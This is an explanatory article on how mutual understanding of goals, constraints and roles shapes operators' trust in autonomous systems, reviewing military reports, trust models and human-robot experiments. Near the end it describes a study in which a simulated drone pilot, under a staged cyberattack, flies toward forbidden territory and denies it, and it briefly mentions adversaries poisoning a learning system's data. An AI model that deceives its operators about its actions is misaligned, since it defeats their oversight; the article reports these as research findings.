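# Shared goals, task constraints and roles as a basis for human trust in autonomous systems

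## The claim and the terms it depends on

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses among courses of action to reach a goal, within limits people set. Examples include aircraft that plan their own routes, self-driving cars, mobile robots and AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. The operator is the person who works with the system, directs it and depends on what it does. Operators usually cannot check each step before the system takes it, so they have to decide in advance how much of the work to leave to the system, and that decision depends largely on trust.

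Trust depends on how good the system is at its job. But two competent partners can still work badly together if they differ, perhaps without knowing it, about what the job is for, what they must not do, or who should do what. Advisers to the US military have proposed that such differences also lower the operator's trust, particularly their expectation of how well the system will perform.

### Two versions of the claim

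*Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), a report from the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist, lists six barriers to human trust in autonomous systems. The system may solve problems in a way no person would, give no account of how it reached a solution, or lack information about its own condition or surroundings. The person and the system may have little mutual understanding of their common goals, have to communicate through an unnatural interface, or have trained too little together.

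Zacharias and colleagues identify a poor understanding of "common goals, task constraints, roles, and so forth" as a barrier to trust. When a person and a system share a task, this poor understanding can make the person lose trust in the system's "anticipated proficiency over the course of task execution". They make this claim in the introduction and repeat it almost word for word in the chapter on trust.

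The wording is cautious ("can lead"), and what falls is expected proficiency, the operator's forecast of how well the system will perform on a given task. An operator may therefore think highly of a robot's record and still expect it to do badly on the current task. The sentence doesn't specify who has misunderstood. The operator may have misread what the system is doing, which better information would fix, or the system may be working from the wrong instructions and need correcting.

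Several of the six barriers come from the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Under the same heading, "Low mutual understanding of common goals", the board wrote that people and machines that work together need common goals and "a mutual knowledge of those common goals". That entry does not mention constraints or roles, but the board discusses both elsewhere in the chapter. For example, it would let only humans change the rules of engagement, which govern when a force may fight.

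The board also described a different kind of damage. Zacharias and colleagues were writing about trust, which is a state of the person, while the board was writing about trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it deserves to have someone depend on it for a given task. Designers try to make a system trustworthy by making it competent, reliable and sound, and the board warned that a poor mutual understanding of goals may undercut those qualities.

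An operator's trust in a robot does not always match the robot's trustworthiness. A robot with the wrong goal is less trustworthy for the task from the start, but the operator's trust does not fall until something looks amiss. An operator who wrongly suspects a mix-up will trust the robot less even though the robot has not changed. The Air Force version therefore depends on an unstated condition, that the operator notices the mismatch in goals or at least its effects.

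Neither group supports the claim with an experiment. The board cites only a set of airliner accidents from the 1990s in which the crew and the flight computer pursued different goals, and Zacharias and colleagues cite no study. Accidents can show that mismatched goals are dangerous, but they do not measure trust, so the claim about trust in both documents is expert judgement.

An earlier volume in the same series, the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), already contained most of the ideas behind this claim. Mica Endsley, then the service's chief scientist, wrote that airman and system must keep their goals aligned as priorities change and must keep track of who is doing what. She tied these needs mainly to coordinated action. Her long list of factors that affect trust includes the system's reliability, how recently it last failed, and the operator's workload and general willingness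 to trust, but not shared goals.

### Goals, constraints and roles

Zacharias and colleagues declined to define autonomy formally and instead described how people would like to instruct an autonomous system. People want to tell it what to do, what not to do and perhaps why, without having to tell it how. This is ordinary delegation, and it requires a shared understanding of the work because the system must work out the method from only the stated goal and limits. An operator who dictates a machine's every movement has little need for a shared understanding of purpose.

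A goal is the outcome the work should bring about and its priority over other outcomes. A task constraint is a limit on how one may reach the goal, such as a deadline, a fuel reserve, a safety rule or a forbidden action. A role is the part of the work assigned to a person or system, along with its authority and duties.

For example, a robot searches a damaged building after an earthquake while its operator stays outside. The operator's goal is for the robot to find survivors fast. One constraint is that the robot must keep enough battery for the return trip. Some rooms are unstable, and the operator's role includes the sole power to approve entry to them.

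Each of these leaves room for a misunderstanding:

- **Goal:** the robot's software may put a complete map of the building first, so that the robot sweeps every empty corridor while the operator waits for news of survivors.
- **Constraint:** the operator may not know about the battery reserve, and may take the robot's turn towards the exit for a breakdown in the search.
- **Role:** the operator may believe that the robot decides for itself which rooms are safe, while the robot stands in a doorway until an approval arrives.

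In all of these cases, the motors, cameras and navigation may work perfectly. But the operator sees the machine waste time, give up early or get stuck, and so has some reason to expect less of it in the next building.

The terms overlap. "Fast" could be part of the goal or a time limit, and the rule about unstable rooms both restricts the robot and divides authority. A workable way to separate constraints from roles is to ask whether a rule determines who decides. The rule about unstable rooms does, whereas the battery reserve limits the search no matter who is in charge.

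Roles can also change during the work. Zacharias and colleagues want autonomous systems to be able to act as subordinate, peer or supervisor, depending on the situation. They give the example of a system already in service on the F-16 fighter, which watches for an impending collision with the ground. The system is subordinate to the pilot until a collision threatens. If the pilot does not respond to its warnings, it takes control and puts the aircraft on a safe path, then returns to its subordinate role once the pilot takes over again. To understand this system's role, a pilot has to know its usual duties, what triggers the change of authority and what reverses it.

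### What "mutual" adds

Suppose the operator and the robot's planning software work with the same battery reserve. That agreement does the operator little good if she has no way to tell that the software includes the reserve. She will act as though it might not, so she will keep asking for battery readings or call the robot back early, and anyone trapped further in will wait longer.

Mutual understanding means that both sides have the same picture of the goals, constraints and roles, and each can count on the other having it. These words are shorthand when applied to a machine. A robot "understands" a constraint if its planning software represents the limit and its actions respect it. It "counts on" the operator if its plan depends on what the operator knows or will do. The robot that waits at the door of an unstable room is counting on the operator to know that it is her role to approve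 entry. If she does not know, the robot will wait until it has only enough battery left to return.

Taken strictly, the requirement that the operator and the robot model each other leads to an infinite regress, because her model of the robot has to include its model of her, and so on. Zacharias and colleagues illustrate this with Alice and the rabbit, who each have a model of the other's model, and expect any practical design to stop at a single level. In a 2015 volume for the U.S. Air Force, Endsley asks for about one level. The system should have a model of how its human partner sees the situation, so that it can estimate what a piece of information will mean to that person, and the person needs an equivalent model of the system.

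Transparency is one means to this end. A transparent system shows what it is trying to do, why, and what it expects to happen. For example, if the search robot's display showed the battery level at which it will turn back, that would answer the operator's doubt about the reserve. Research on human teams uses two related concepts. Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that partners in a joint activity share and keep up to date. Shared mental models are team members' similar internal pictures of the task, the equipment and each other.

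### Trust, reliance and calibration

Zacharias and colleagues quote a definition of trust from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Being vulnerable means having something important to lose, so the question of trust arises only when something is at stake.

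Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. People cooperate with partners they distrust when they have no alternative or when someone else will punish a betrayal. An employee whose boss always "shoots the messenger" can predict the boss's reaction, and for that reason keeps bad news to himself. Similarly, an operator who has worked out that the robot prioritizes mapping over finding survivors can predict its route down the next corridor, but will be less willing to depend on it. To trust the robot, the operator must therefore accept its goal as well as know it.

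Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for parties that seem to act with a will of their own, which fits coworkers better than machines. *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of research on how people come to depend on automated equipment, extended the idea to any agent, human or machine, that acts on a person's behalf. It defines trust as the attitude that such an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The definitions differ because a willingness is close to an intention, and Lee and See distinguish attitudes from intentions. They agree on the points relevant here, and can be combined to define trust as willingness to depend on the system, at some risk, because one expects it to do what matters.

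This account includes the operator's goals in the definition of trust. Lee and See also quote Barber's older definition of trust as an expectation of "technically competent role performance", which ties competence to a role. Part of the Air Force claim is therefore close to true by definition. An operator who believes that the robot is pursuing some other goal has, to that extent, less reason to expect its help with her own. Definitions cannot settle whether operators notice such gaps in practice, how far their trust then falls, or what restores it.

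The literature on trustworthiness covers more than skill, although the word "proficiency" may seem to limit the claim to it. Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that make someone trustworthy: ability (skill in the relevant domain), benevolence (a wish to do good to the person who trusts), and integrity (adherence to principles that person accepts). A partner can have any one of them without the others. Benevolence is hard to apply to a search robot, but integrity corresponds fairly well to whether the robot keeps to the limits its operator cares about. A robot that finds people quickly but ignores the rule about unstable rooms would lack integrity in this sense.

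Reliance is the act of leaving a task to the system. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that also depends on workload, lack of time and the effort of switching the automation on. The search operator might trust the robot but still steer it by hand, because setting up the automatic mode isn't worth the time for one short stairwell. Or she might distrust it but send it in anyway, because nobody else can enter the building. An experiment that records only how often people use a system therefore measures reliance, and drawing conclusions about trust from it requires further argument.

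Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that is too high overtrust and trust that is too low distrust, and connect them with misuse and disuse respectively. In misuse, people rely on automation where they should not, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for a day until the ship ran aground. In disuse, people reject automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers. Other terms for well-placed trust include "appropriate", "warranted" and "justified" trust, which Mehrotra et al. (2024) list alongside calibration among the keywords of a systematic review.

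Calibration also has to be specific to each function of a system. An operator may reasonably trust the robot to climb rubble while doubting its choice of which floor to search first. A loss of trust after a misunderstanding can be well or poorly calibrated too. If the robot turns back to protect its battery reserve and the operator, unaware of the reserve, concludes that it is defective, she trusts it too little. But if the robot is mapping corridors instead of looking for people, she is right to trust it less.

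## How an operator judges what a system will be able to do

Before the search robot enters the next building, its operator has to estimate how well it will do there. She may have watched it work, learned something about its software, or read what its makers built it for. Lee and See call these kinds of evidence performance, process and purpose, and later researchers have largely adopted the same division.

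### Performance, process and purpose

Performance is what the system does and has done, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Lee and See measure it against the operator's goals, so a robot that maps every corridor flawlessly has performed badly if the operator wanted it to find survivors. Process is how the system works. Operators tend to trust a system if they can understand its algorithms and those algorithms seem suited to the situation. Purpose is why the designers built the system, and whether the operator is using it for the kind of work they intended.

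People also infer a system's behaviour, workings and purpose from one another. An operator who has seen the robot head towards voices may conclude that its software gives priority to sound, and that its designers therefore meant it to find people. She can also reason in the opposite direction, using a brochure about a rescue robot to predict how it will behave in rubble. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when such inferences contradict each other or what the operator sees. People similarly lose trust in managers whose actions don't fit their stated intentions. This comes close to explaining the Air Force claim. An operator who sees a supposed rescue robot sweeping empty corridors has conflicting evidence about it, even if it sweeps them well.

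Operators do not always gather this evidence in the same order. Muir, whose doctoral research began the experimental study of trust in machines, expected trust in a machine to develop as it does between partners, from predictable behaviour through dependability to faith. But in her later experiments with Neville Moray, faith mattered early on, after operators had read a description of what the automation was for. Lee and See explain that people often first encounter a machine with a clear statement of its purpose but no record of its performance. An operator's first predictions of what a machine will be able to do may therefore rest almost entirely on what she believes it is meant to do.

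A forecast based on only one kind of evidence is also more fragile. Lee and See cite research on personal relationships in which trust based on a partner's motives was less fragile than trust based only on reliable behaviour.

### Where goals, constraints and roles fit in

Muir took part of her theory from the sociologist Bernard Barber. His account of trust includes the expectations that people will perform their roles competently, that the world will carry on as usual (persistence), and that some people will put our interests ahead of their own (fiduciary duty). Mayer and colleagues use three similar factors, which are ability, integrity and benevolence. The first three columns below match up the schemes as Lee and See do, and the last column suggests where a misunderstanding would cause harm.

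| Lee and See | Barber | Mayer and colleagues | Misunderstanding most likely to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Competent performance of a role | Ability | Roles, and the goal that defines success |
| Process | Persistence | Integrity | Task constraints |
| Purpose | Fiduciary duty | Benevolence | Goals |

The match between the columns is loose. A robot that breaks the rule about unstable rooms every time is persistent, but it lacks integrity.

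Goals belong most obviously with purpose, but they affect the whole table, since nobody can judge a system's performance or the suitability of its algorithm without knowing the aim. Purpose in Lee and See's sense is also broader than the goal of a particular task. They concede that automation has no intentions of its own but argue that it embodies its designers' intentions, which the operator may not have learned. An operator could know that the designers built a robot to find survivors without knowing that someone set it this morning to complete a map.

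Of Mayer's three qualities, constraints fit best under integrity. Zacharias and colleagues, who apply these qualities to autonomous systems, take integrity to cover the values a system holds and whether it is transparent about them. They also warn that programming errors and cyberattacks can compromise integrity. For example, an adversary might feed false data to a system that learns from data. The operator could then know the limits the designers intended but wrongly assume that the system still operates within them.

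Only Barber's scheme mentions roles by name. Lee and See discuss them as a shortcut to trust: people trust engineers they have never met because engineers are trained and regulated. They warn that such trust is fragile when something abnormal disrupts the roles. In one set of experiments, trust fell substantially once the experimenters removed a binding contract that had defined what each party had to do. An operator who relies on a robot because "it handles the navigation" is taking the same shortcut, and has little else to base her trust on if it stops at a door and waits for her.

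### A simple model of expected proficiency

The schemes list what an operator takes into account, but they give no idea of how much a doubt about shared goals should count. A short formula helps with that. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and does not come from the trust literature:

**expected proficiency = P(match) × P(success if matched) + P(no match) × P(success if not)**

P stands for the operator's estimate of a probability. A "match" means that she and the robot have the same understanding of the goal, constraints and roles for this task, and "success" means success by her standard. The last term is above zero because a robot mapping corridors will sometimes come across a survivor anyway.

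Suppose the operator thinks the robot succeeds 90% of the time when she and the robot are matched and 30% of the time when they are not. If she is 95% sure of a match, she puts its chance of success at 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87. Then she notices the robot spending a long time in an empty corridor, and her confidence in a match drops to 60%. Her estimate falls to 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.66, although neither the robot's skill nor her opinion of it has changed.

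If she can succeed 75% of the time by steering the robot by hand, she will leave the search to the robot in the first case and take over in the second. The two options are equally likely to succeed when 0.3 + 0.6 × P(match) = 0.75, so P(match) = 0.75. She therefore takes over once she thinks the chance of a mismatch is above 25%.

Whether she is right to take over depends on what the robot is trying to do. If it is looking for survivors after all, she has lowered the chance of success from 90% to 75%. If it is making a map, she has raised the chance from 30% to 75%.

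The formula also implies that doubt about a match lowers the forecast more for a skilled system than for a clumsy one. Each ten-point fall in P(match) lowers the forecast here by six points, because the two success rates are 60 points apart. For a robot that succeeds 50% of the time when matched and 30% when not, the same fall lowers the forecast by only two points. In a building with a single corridor, where mapping and searching follow the same route, the two rates would be nearly equal and a misunderstanding about the goal would hardly matter.

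The model leaves out a good deal. In the model, a match is all or nothing, although a robot can have the right goal and the wrong battery limit. The model also describes a forecast, while trust includes feeling. Lee and See regard trust as ultimately an emotional response and point out that experts seldom make conscious calculations of this sort.

An operator sometimes has good reason to choose the option with the lower chance of success. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee's review of the research, notes that it can make sense to rely on an AI that does a task worse than a person would, if that frees the person for something more important. An operator with three radio calls to answer might reasonably accept a 0.66 chance of success.

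### What moves trust in practice

Early experiments strongly suggest that operators base their trust on how competent a system seems. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), operators supervised a simulated industrial process that they could run automatically or by hand. Their trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. They used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they distrusted it.

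Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly lowered operators' trust, even when it did not affect the whole system's performance. Operators apparently treated a harmless error as a clue to what the automation might do next, since they would have ignored it if they were judging only by results.

They were also fairly selective about which parts they stopped trusting. Distrust spread between functions of the same component, but not to independent components. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reports that a pump's poor display reduced people's trust in the pump's control system, which was working well.

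These results are weak evidence against a role for shared goals, because in a simulated plant there is hardly any doubt about what a pump is for or who is supposed to run it. Every participant would have put P(match) close to 1, which left only competence to vary. The National Academies committee similarly criticises most of the literature on trust in teams, AI and automation for assuming a shared goal. The committee thinks people may distrust an AI system that performs well if it acts on wider information than they have and its goals diverge from theirs as a result. This is expert judgement, and testing it would take experiments that vary the goals.

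Operators can to some extent distinguish evidence about a system's performance from evidence about its process. In an experiment by Lee and Moray, described by Lee and See, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust on separate scales. Changes in the plant's performance showed up most in the performance ratings, while the presence or absence of a fault influenced the process ratings most.

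Trust based on performance depends on more than the success rate. Some studies have found a level of reliability below which trust falls quickly, but Lee and See report estimates of that level at 90%, 70% and 60% for different systems. A small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant error did. People also kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

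Air traffic controllers have shown similar tolerance at work towards Short-Term Conflict Alert, a program that warns them when aircraft may come too close together. They came to accept and rely on it despite known reliability problems, including alerts about situations they already had under control. The *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* conclude that controllers will trust automation if they understand its limitations and can see the benefit of using it. In the model, knowing where a system fails lets the operator make separate forecasts for easy and hard cases, instead of one low forecast for everything.

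There is also evidence that operators compare the automation with doing the job by hand. Operators with high confidence in themselves and low trust in the automation tended towards manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended towards the automatic controller. In a study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who needed it less. But the 75% in the example is also a belief, and may be too high. Lee and See mention an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

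Beliefs about roles can change how strongly trust affects the decision to delegate, even when the machine stays the same. Lewandowsky and colleagues let people in another simulated plant hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator, but the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust mattered more to the decision when people thought they were dealing with a machine. One explanation, which Lee and See relay, is that people feel they keep the final responsibility when they delegate to automation but share it when they delegate to a person.

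### Reliability against other factors

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies to estimate the average size of an effect. Hancock, Billings and colleagues published an influential one in 2011, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. They collected 29 studies and sorted the possible influences on trust into factors related to the human, the robot and the environment.

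Across all factors, the average correlation with trust was a modest 0.26. In experiments that varied some factor, trust differed by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. The robot's performance had the strongest association with trust, and the environment had a moderate one. There was little evidence that characteristics of the human mattered.

This supports the view that operators mostly judge by results, but it is weak evidence against the Air Force claim. Hancock and colleagues group shared mental models with culture, communication and the type of task as environmental factors, so their averages do not isolate the effect of a shared understanding of the work.

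Ten years later, the findings were more balanced. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues drew on 65 articles for *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and found that factors in all three groups predicted trust in AI, including the AI's reliability and how humanlike it seemed. The National Academies committee also concludes that qualities of the person, the technology and the environment all influence trust.

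More recent evidence comes from a quiz tournament reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), with teams drawn from 23 experienced trivia players and 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, any human or AI player could buzz in and answer alone, and a wrong answer could lose the whole team points. The humans could "mute" an AI teammate to stop it from buzzing. Muting therefore directly measured whether the humans would let an AI answer for the team before they had seen its answer.

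An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it. Teams also muted up to 30% more on subjects that were hard for the AIs, such as music and spatial reasoning, so they were predicting how an agent would do on the next task as well as reacting to how it did on the last one. Muting raised the average score of eight of the nine teams. These eight captured 79% of the points that a team with perfect foresight could have gained by muting. Still, 73% of muting decisions came later than the ideal moment, and only 9% came at it.

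The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind the best of late 2026, so their error rates are out of date. The findings about how people responded to the errors will probably stay relevant longer.

The tournament also shows how trust can depend on the role. A muted agent still offered suggestions in the rounds where the team discussed its answer, so players could reject its judgement about when to buzz and still use its knowledge. One agent heard a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, buzzed with 90% confidence and answered "Willy Wonka". The answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. The players could hardly tell whether the agent knew too little, which would be a lack of skill, or was too willing to take risks on their behalf, which would be a mismatch over how to play.

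### Questionnaires on ability and intentions

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it, and the result depends on what they ask. A single question such as "How much do you trust this system?" lets respondents decide what trust means. The *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* report that Muir's operators mostly took trust to mean expecting the machine to do its job properly. Such a rating may miss a loss of confidence in the machine's aims, or record it as a loss of confidence in its skill.

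Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust separates the two more explicitly. Respondents rate a robot on words that describe performance, such as "reliable" and "capable", and on words that describe moral character, such as "sincere" and "ethical". For any word, they can also answer that it does not fit. Without that option, someone who finds it absurd to call a vacuum cleaner sincere might give it a low score, which would look like distrust.

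Other scales divide trust differently. A 2000 scale from Jian and colleagues has separate factors for trust and distrust, while a 2017 scale from Chancey and colleagues separates performance, process and purpose. Scores on the two scales are only weakly related, so two experiments that both report on "trust in automation" can be measuring largely different things. The National Academies committee sees merit in measuring distrust separately, because there is some evidence that it is more than a low level of trust.

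None of these scales quite measures a mismatch between the operator's task and the robot's. A robot that is making a map might be reliable, capable and sincere, and still be useless to someone looking for survivors. A researcher could better test the Air Force claim by asking operators for three separate estimates: how likely the robot is to put survivors first, how likely it is to find them if it does, and how well it will do overall. If only the first and last estimates fell after a misunderstanding, that would directly support the claim.

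### When the robot reports its own expected proficiency

An autonomous system can help its operator predict what it will be able to do. Zacharias and colleagues want such systems to monitor their own condition and surroundings so that they can anticipate when their proficiency will rise or fall. A robot that reports "I will probably reach the third floor, but not with this much smoke" gives its operator an estimate for the present task, which a track record cannot provide.

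In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), Nicholas Conlon, Nisar Ahmed and Daniel Szafir describe a way for a robot to help its operator judge what it will be able to do. The robot uses its model of the world to predict how the task will turn out, and reports its confidence in various outcomes. During the task, it compares its observations with the model's predictions. If the difference passes a threshold, it recalculates its confidence and sends the operator a new report. In simulated and real navigation tasks, the comparison responded to unexpected observations. Without the threshold, the robot would reassess itself at every step and use much of its computation on forecasts.

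Such reports help only if they are accurate. In the quiz tournament, agents attached a confidence score to each suggestion, but when humans and AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's confidence worked little better than chance. One agent was 93% confident that the element midway between boron and fluorine was carbon, while another was 87% confident of the right answer, nitrogen. Specific explanations were more useful. Gor and colleagues found that teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited particular clues from the question. But the features that persuaded people, such as quotations, differed from those that predicted a correct answer, such as coherent reasoning.

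The robot can estimate its chance of success only against the goal it has. If that goal is a complete map and the operator wants something else, a report of 90% confidence may be accurate for the map but wrong for the outcome she wants. The number would raise her estimate of the robot's skill without changing P(match). A more useful report would name the outcome along with the confidence, as in "90% likely to map the whole floor before the battery reaches its reserve". The operator could then see that the robot has the wrong goal and correct it before it goes in.

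## How an unexpected action lowers trust, and what restores it

Operators often discover a misunderstanding only when the system does something unexpected. Suppose the search robot now has the right goal and is looking for survivors. Halfway along a corridor it turns round and heads for the exit, because its battery has reached the reserve for the return trip. Its operator does not know about the reserve. This is an automation surprise, meaning automated behaviour that the operator did not expect and cannot readily explain. The term comes from research on cockpits.

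### From surprise to takeover

As far as the operator can tell, the robot has given up the search for no reason. Most of the explanations she can think of reflect badly on the robot. A sensor may have failed, or the robot may be following some priority other than hers.

If she suspects a faulty sensor, she will doubt the robot wherever it needs that sensor, but she has reason to doubt it everywhere if she suspects its priorities. She also may not forgive a deliberate decision more easily than a malfunction. Kox (2025) points to research suggesting that people do not necessarily like machines to take the risks and make the hard choices that they accept from other people.

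An operator who blames the robot's skill or intentions expects less of it on the next task and treats it differently. Lee and See observed that people tend to reject automation they do not trust. Rejection is the most visible response, but *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) lists earlier signs that a robot might detect: the person delegates fewer tasks to it, watches it more closely, overrides it more often, keeps further away from it or voices frustration.

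Rosenthal and Carter (2021) measured how much supervisors needed to watch the robot by using what they call neglect tolerance, a supervisor's willingness to work on her own task while the robot acts alone. For a supervisor with low neglect tolerance, watching the robot is in effect a second job, and this is a real burden even if the robot never makes a mistake.

A wrong diagnosis can also last a long time. If the operator sends a different robot next time, she will never find out that this one was right to turn back. But an unexpected action doesn't always lead to this. She may be on the radio and miss the turn, guess the reason for it, or have no other robot to send.

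### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much one odd act can matter. The numbers here are invented. Before the turn, the operator believes with probability 0.9 that the robot is competent. She thinks a competent robot would turn back for no reason known to her with probability 0.08, and an incompetent one with probability 0.5. After the turn:

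**belief in competence = (0.9 × 0.08) ÷ (0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.072 ÷ 0.122 ≈ 0.59**

Now suppose the robot does the same thing, but she knows the battery rule and thinks a competent robot with this much charge left would turn back with probability 0.6. Her belief that the robot is competent rises slightly, to 0.54 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.92, because a competent robot is now a little more likely than an incompetent one to turn back.

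In this calculation, trust falls only when an action seems more typical of an incompetent robot than of a competent one. If both kinds were equally unlikely to turn back, the turn would surprise her but leave her belief at 0.9. An action can seem more typical of an incompetent robot because she lacks a piece of information.

The robot could also report the reserve after it has turned. If the operator accepts the report, she can recalculate her belief as 0.92. If she gives the report only an even chance of being true, the probability that a competent robot would turn back is 0.34, midway between 0.08 and 0.6, and her belief comes to 0.86. So even a half-believed explanation should restore most of the lost trust, as long as she does not take the explanation itself as a sign of trouble.

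Some formal models of trust are based only on results, not reasons. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Each success adds a fixed amount to α and each failure adds a fixed amount to β, and these amounts differ from person to person. Average trust is α ÷ (α + β).

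In another example with invented numbers, someone starts with α = 9 and β = 1, which gives an average trust of 0.9. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 5 to β, so a single failure lowers the average to 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6. Getting back to 0.9 then takes 45 successes in a row. In the model, a robot's recommendation counts as a success if it turned out at least as well as the alternative by the person's own priorities. Advice that was sound only by some other standard would still count as a failure, and no explanation could change that.

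The two models therefore differ on how trust recovers. A good explanation should restore it almost at once if operators reason about causes, but if they keep a tally of results, only further successes will slowly restore it.

### Experiments in which the robot had a reason

To isolate the effect of a misunderstanding, an experimenter has to keep the robot's action the same and vary only what the person knows about it. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with a computer game. Each of 38 players searched a burning building with a robot teammate for about 20 minutes. The player could put out half of the fires alone but needed the robot's help with the other half.

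Halfway through the game, the player called the robot to a fire, but it did not come because it was helping someone else leave the building. The player could not see this. Half the players received the message "I'm busy." The others were told in a message that the robot first had to help someone evacuate. In both groups, the robot returned after 30 seconds and the rest of the game was identical.

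The players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game:

| | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

By the end, players who knew the reason for the robot's action had regained 98% of the trust they had lost, while the others had regained about half of theirs. The robot's later help was the same for everyone, so the difference must come from the messages. This is the most direct evidence so far that not knowing why a system acted can lower trust in it, apart from any mistake it makes.

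However, the explanation hardly reduced the initial fall in trust, although the Bayes calculation implies that it should have prevented most of it. Webb and colleagues suggest that an immediate emotional response to rejection may be separate from the more considered judgement that follows. The timing of the low rating may also matter, because players gave it right after the refusal, when they faced a fire with no help on the way and could not depend on the robot, however good its reason.

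"I'm busy" is curt, while the longer message is more polite and describes a rescue, so some of the difference may be a reaction to tone or to a good deed rather than to the added information. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because each group had only 19 players.

A longer questionnaire, which players answered before and after the game, gave weaker support. Total trust scores fell by 6.4 points among players who did not know the reason and by 5.8 points among those who did. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are too similar to show that the explanation helped. But on individual questions, ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rose among players who knew the reason and fell among those who did not. The explanation seems to have mattered most for what players believed about the robot's intentions.

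Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023), in *Explanations and trust*, studied a search robot that left its planned route. They chose a deviation because an unexpected action is not necessarily an error. The 148 participants watched online videos in which the robot first followed its plan and then deviated from it. A debriefing between a person and the robot followed each search, and after the deviation the robot's explanation took one of four forms.

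Trust still fell, and so did ratings of the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity, so participants doubted both its skill and its intentions. They also held the robot more responsible for what happened and the human less responsible. Trust fell least when the robot explained its deviation by referring to what it had sensed in its surroundings. The robot behaved the same way in every condition, so this difference is also evidence about how understanding affects trust. However, the participants were watching a video and had nothing to lose, so they were not vulnerable in the way that definitions of trust require.

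Which reason the robot gives also seems to matter. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions during a navigation task. Trust recovered best when the robot attributed the departure to outside circumstances, and worst when it attributed it to a lapse of integrity. The search robot's battery reserve falls between these two kinds of reason, because someone chose to build that limit into the robot, but for a purpose the operator would probably accept.

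### Experiments in which the machine was wrong

Most experiments on lost trust use real faults, so they show how people react to errors but provide little evidence on whether a shared understanding of the work would have made a difference.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. An automated aid also judged whether a soldier was present in each slide. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who knew why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more.

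As in the battery example, knowing the cause of an odd result makes it less damning. But the students' trust rose "even when the trust was unwarranted". Explaining an error helps people know what kind of mistake to expect, but it does not make the mistake rarer. The students apparently trusted the aid more because its errors had been explained.

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, tracked trust for much longer. They formed 22 crews to fly a simulated drone and photograph targets. In each crew, two participants served as navigator and photographer. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a trained experimenter using a restricted vocabulary. Each crew flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes over two sessions, a week or two apart.

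The researchers introduced faults during the missions. Sometimes the display broke down, and sometimes the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew needed. In the last ten minutes of the final mission, a simulated cyberattack sent the drone towards enemy territory while the pilot denied that it was going there. Crews overcame nearly two thirds of the other faults, but only 41% of crews dealt with the attack.

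Trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale between the end of the fourth mission and the end of the tenth. McNeese and colleagues measured trust only at those two points, and the second questionnaire came straight after the pilot had flown towards forbidden territory and denied it. Much of the fall could therefore have happened in the last ten minutes rather than gradually over many missions. Trust in the crew as a whole also fell, from 3.24 to 2.35.

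The study also found that low-performing crews trusted the pilot less than middling crews did, but on only one of 25 questions. Asked whether they would tell the pilot about their own mistakes even if they could not monitor what it did, members of low-performing crews averaged 3.31 and members of middling crews 4.35. The best crews averaged 3.79, which was not clearly different from either. McNeese and colleagues leave open whether low trust made crews perform badly or bad performance lowered their trust.

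Participants wished more strongly for a good way to monitor the pilot (4.18) than to monitor their human crewmate (3.30). They were also less comfortable giving the pilot a critical task they could not monitor than giving one to the crewmate. This is the close monitoring that follows a loss of trust, though here the pilot had given participants at least some reason for it.
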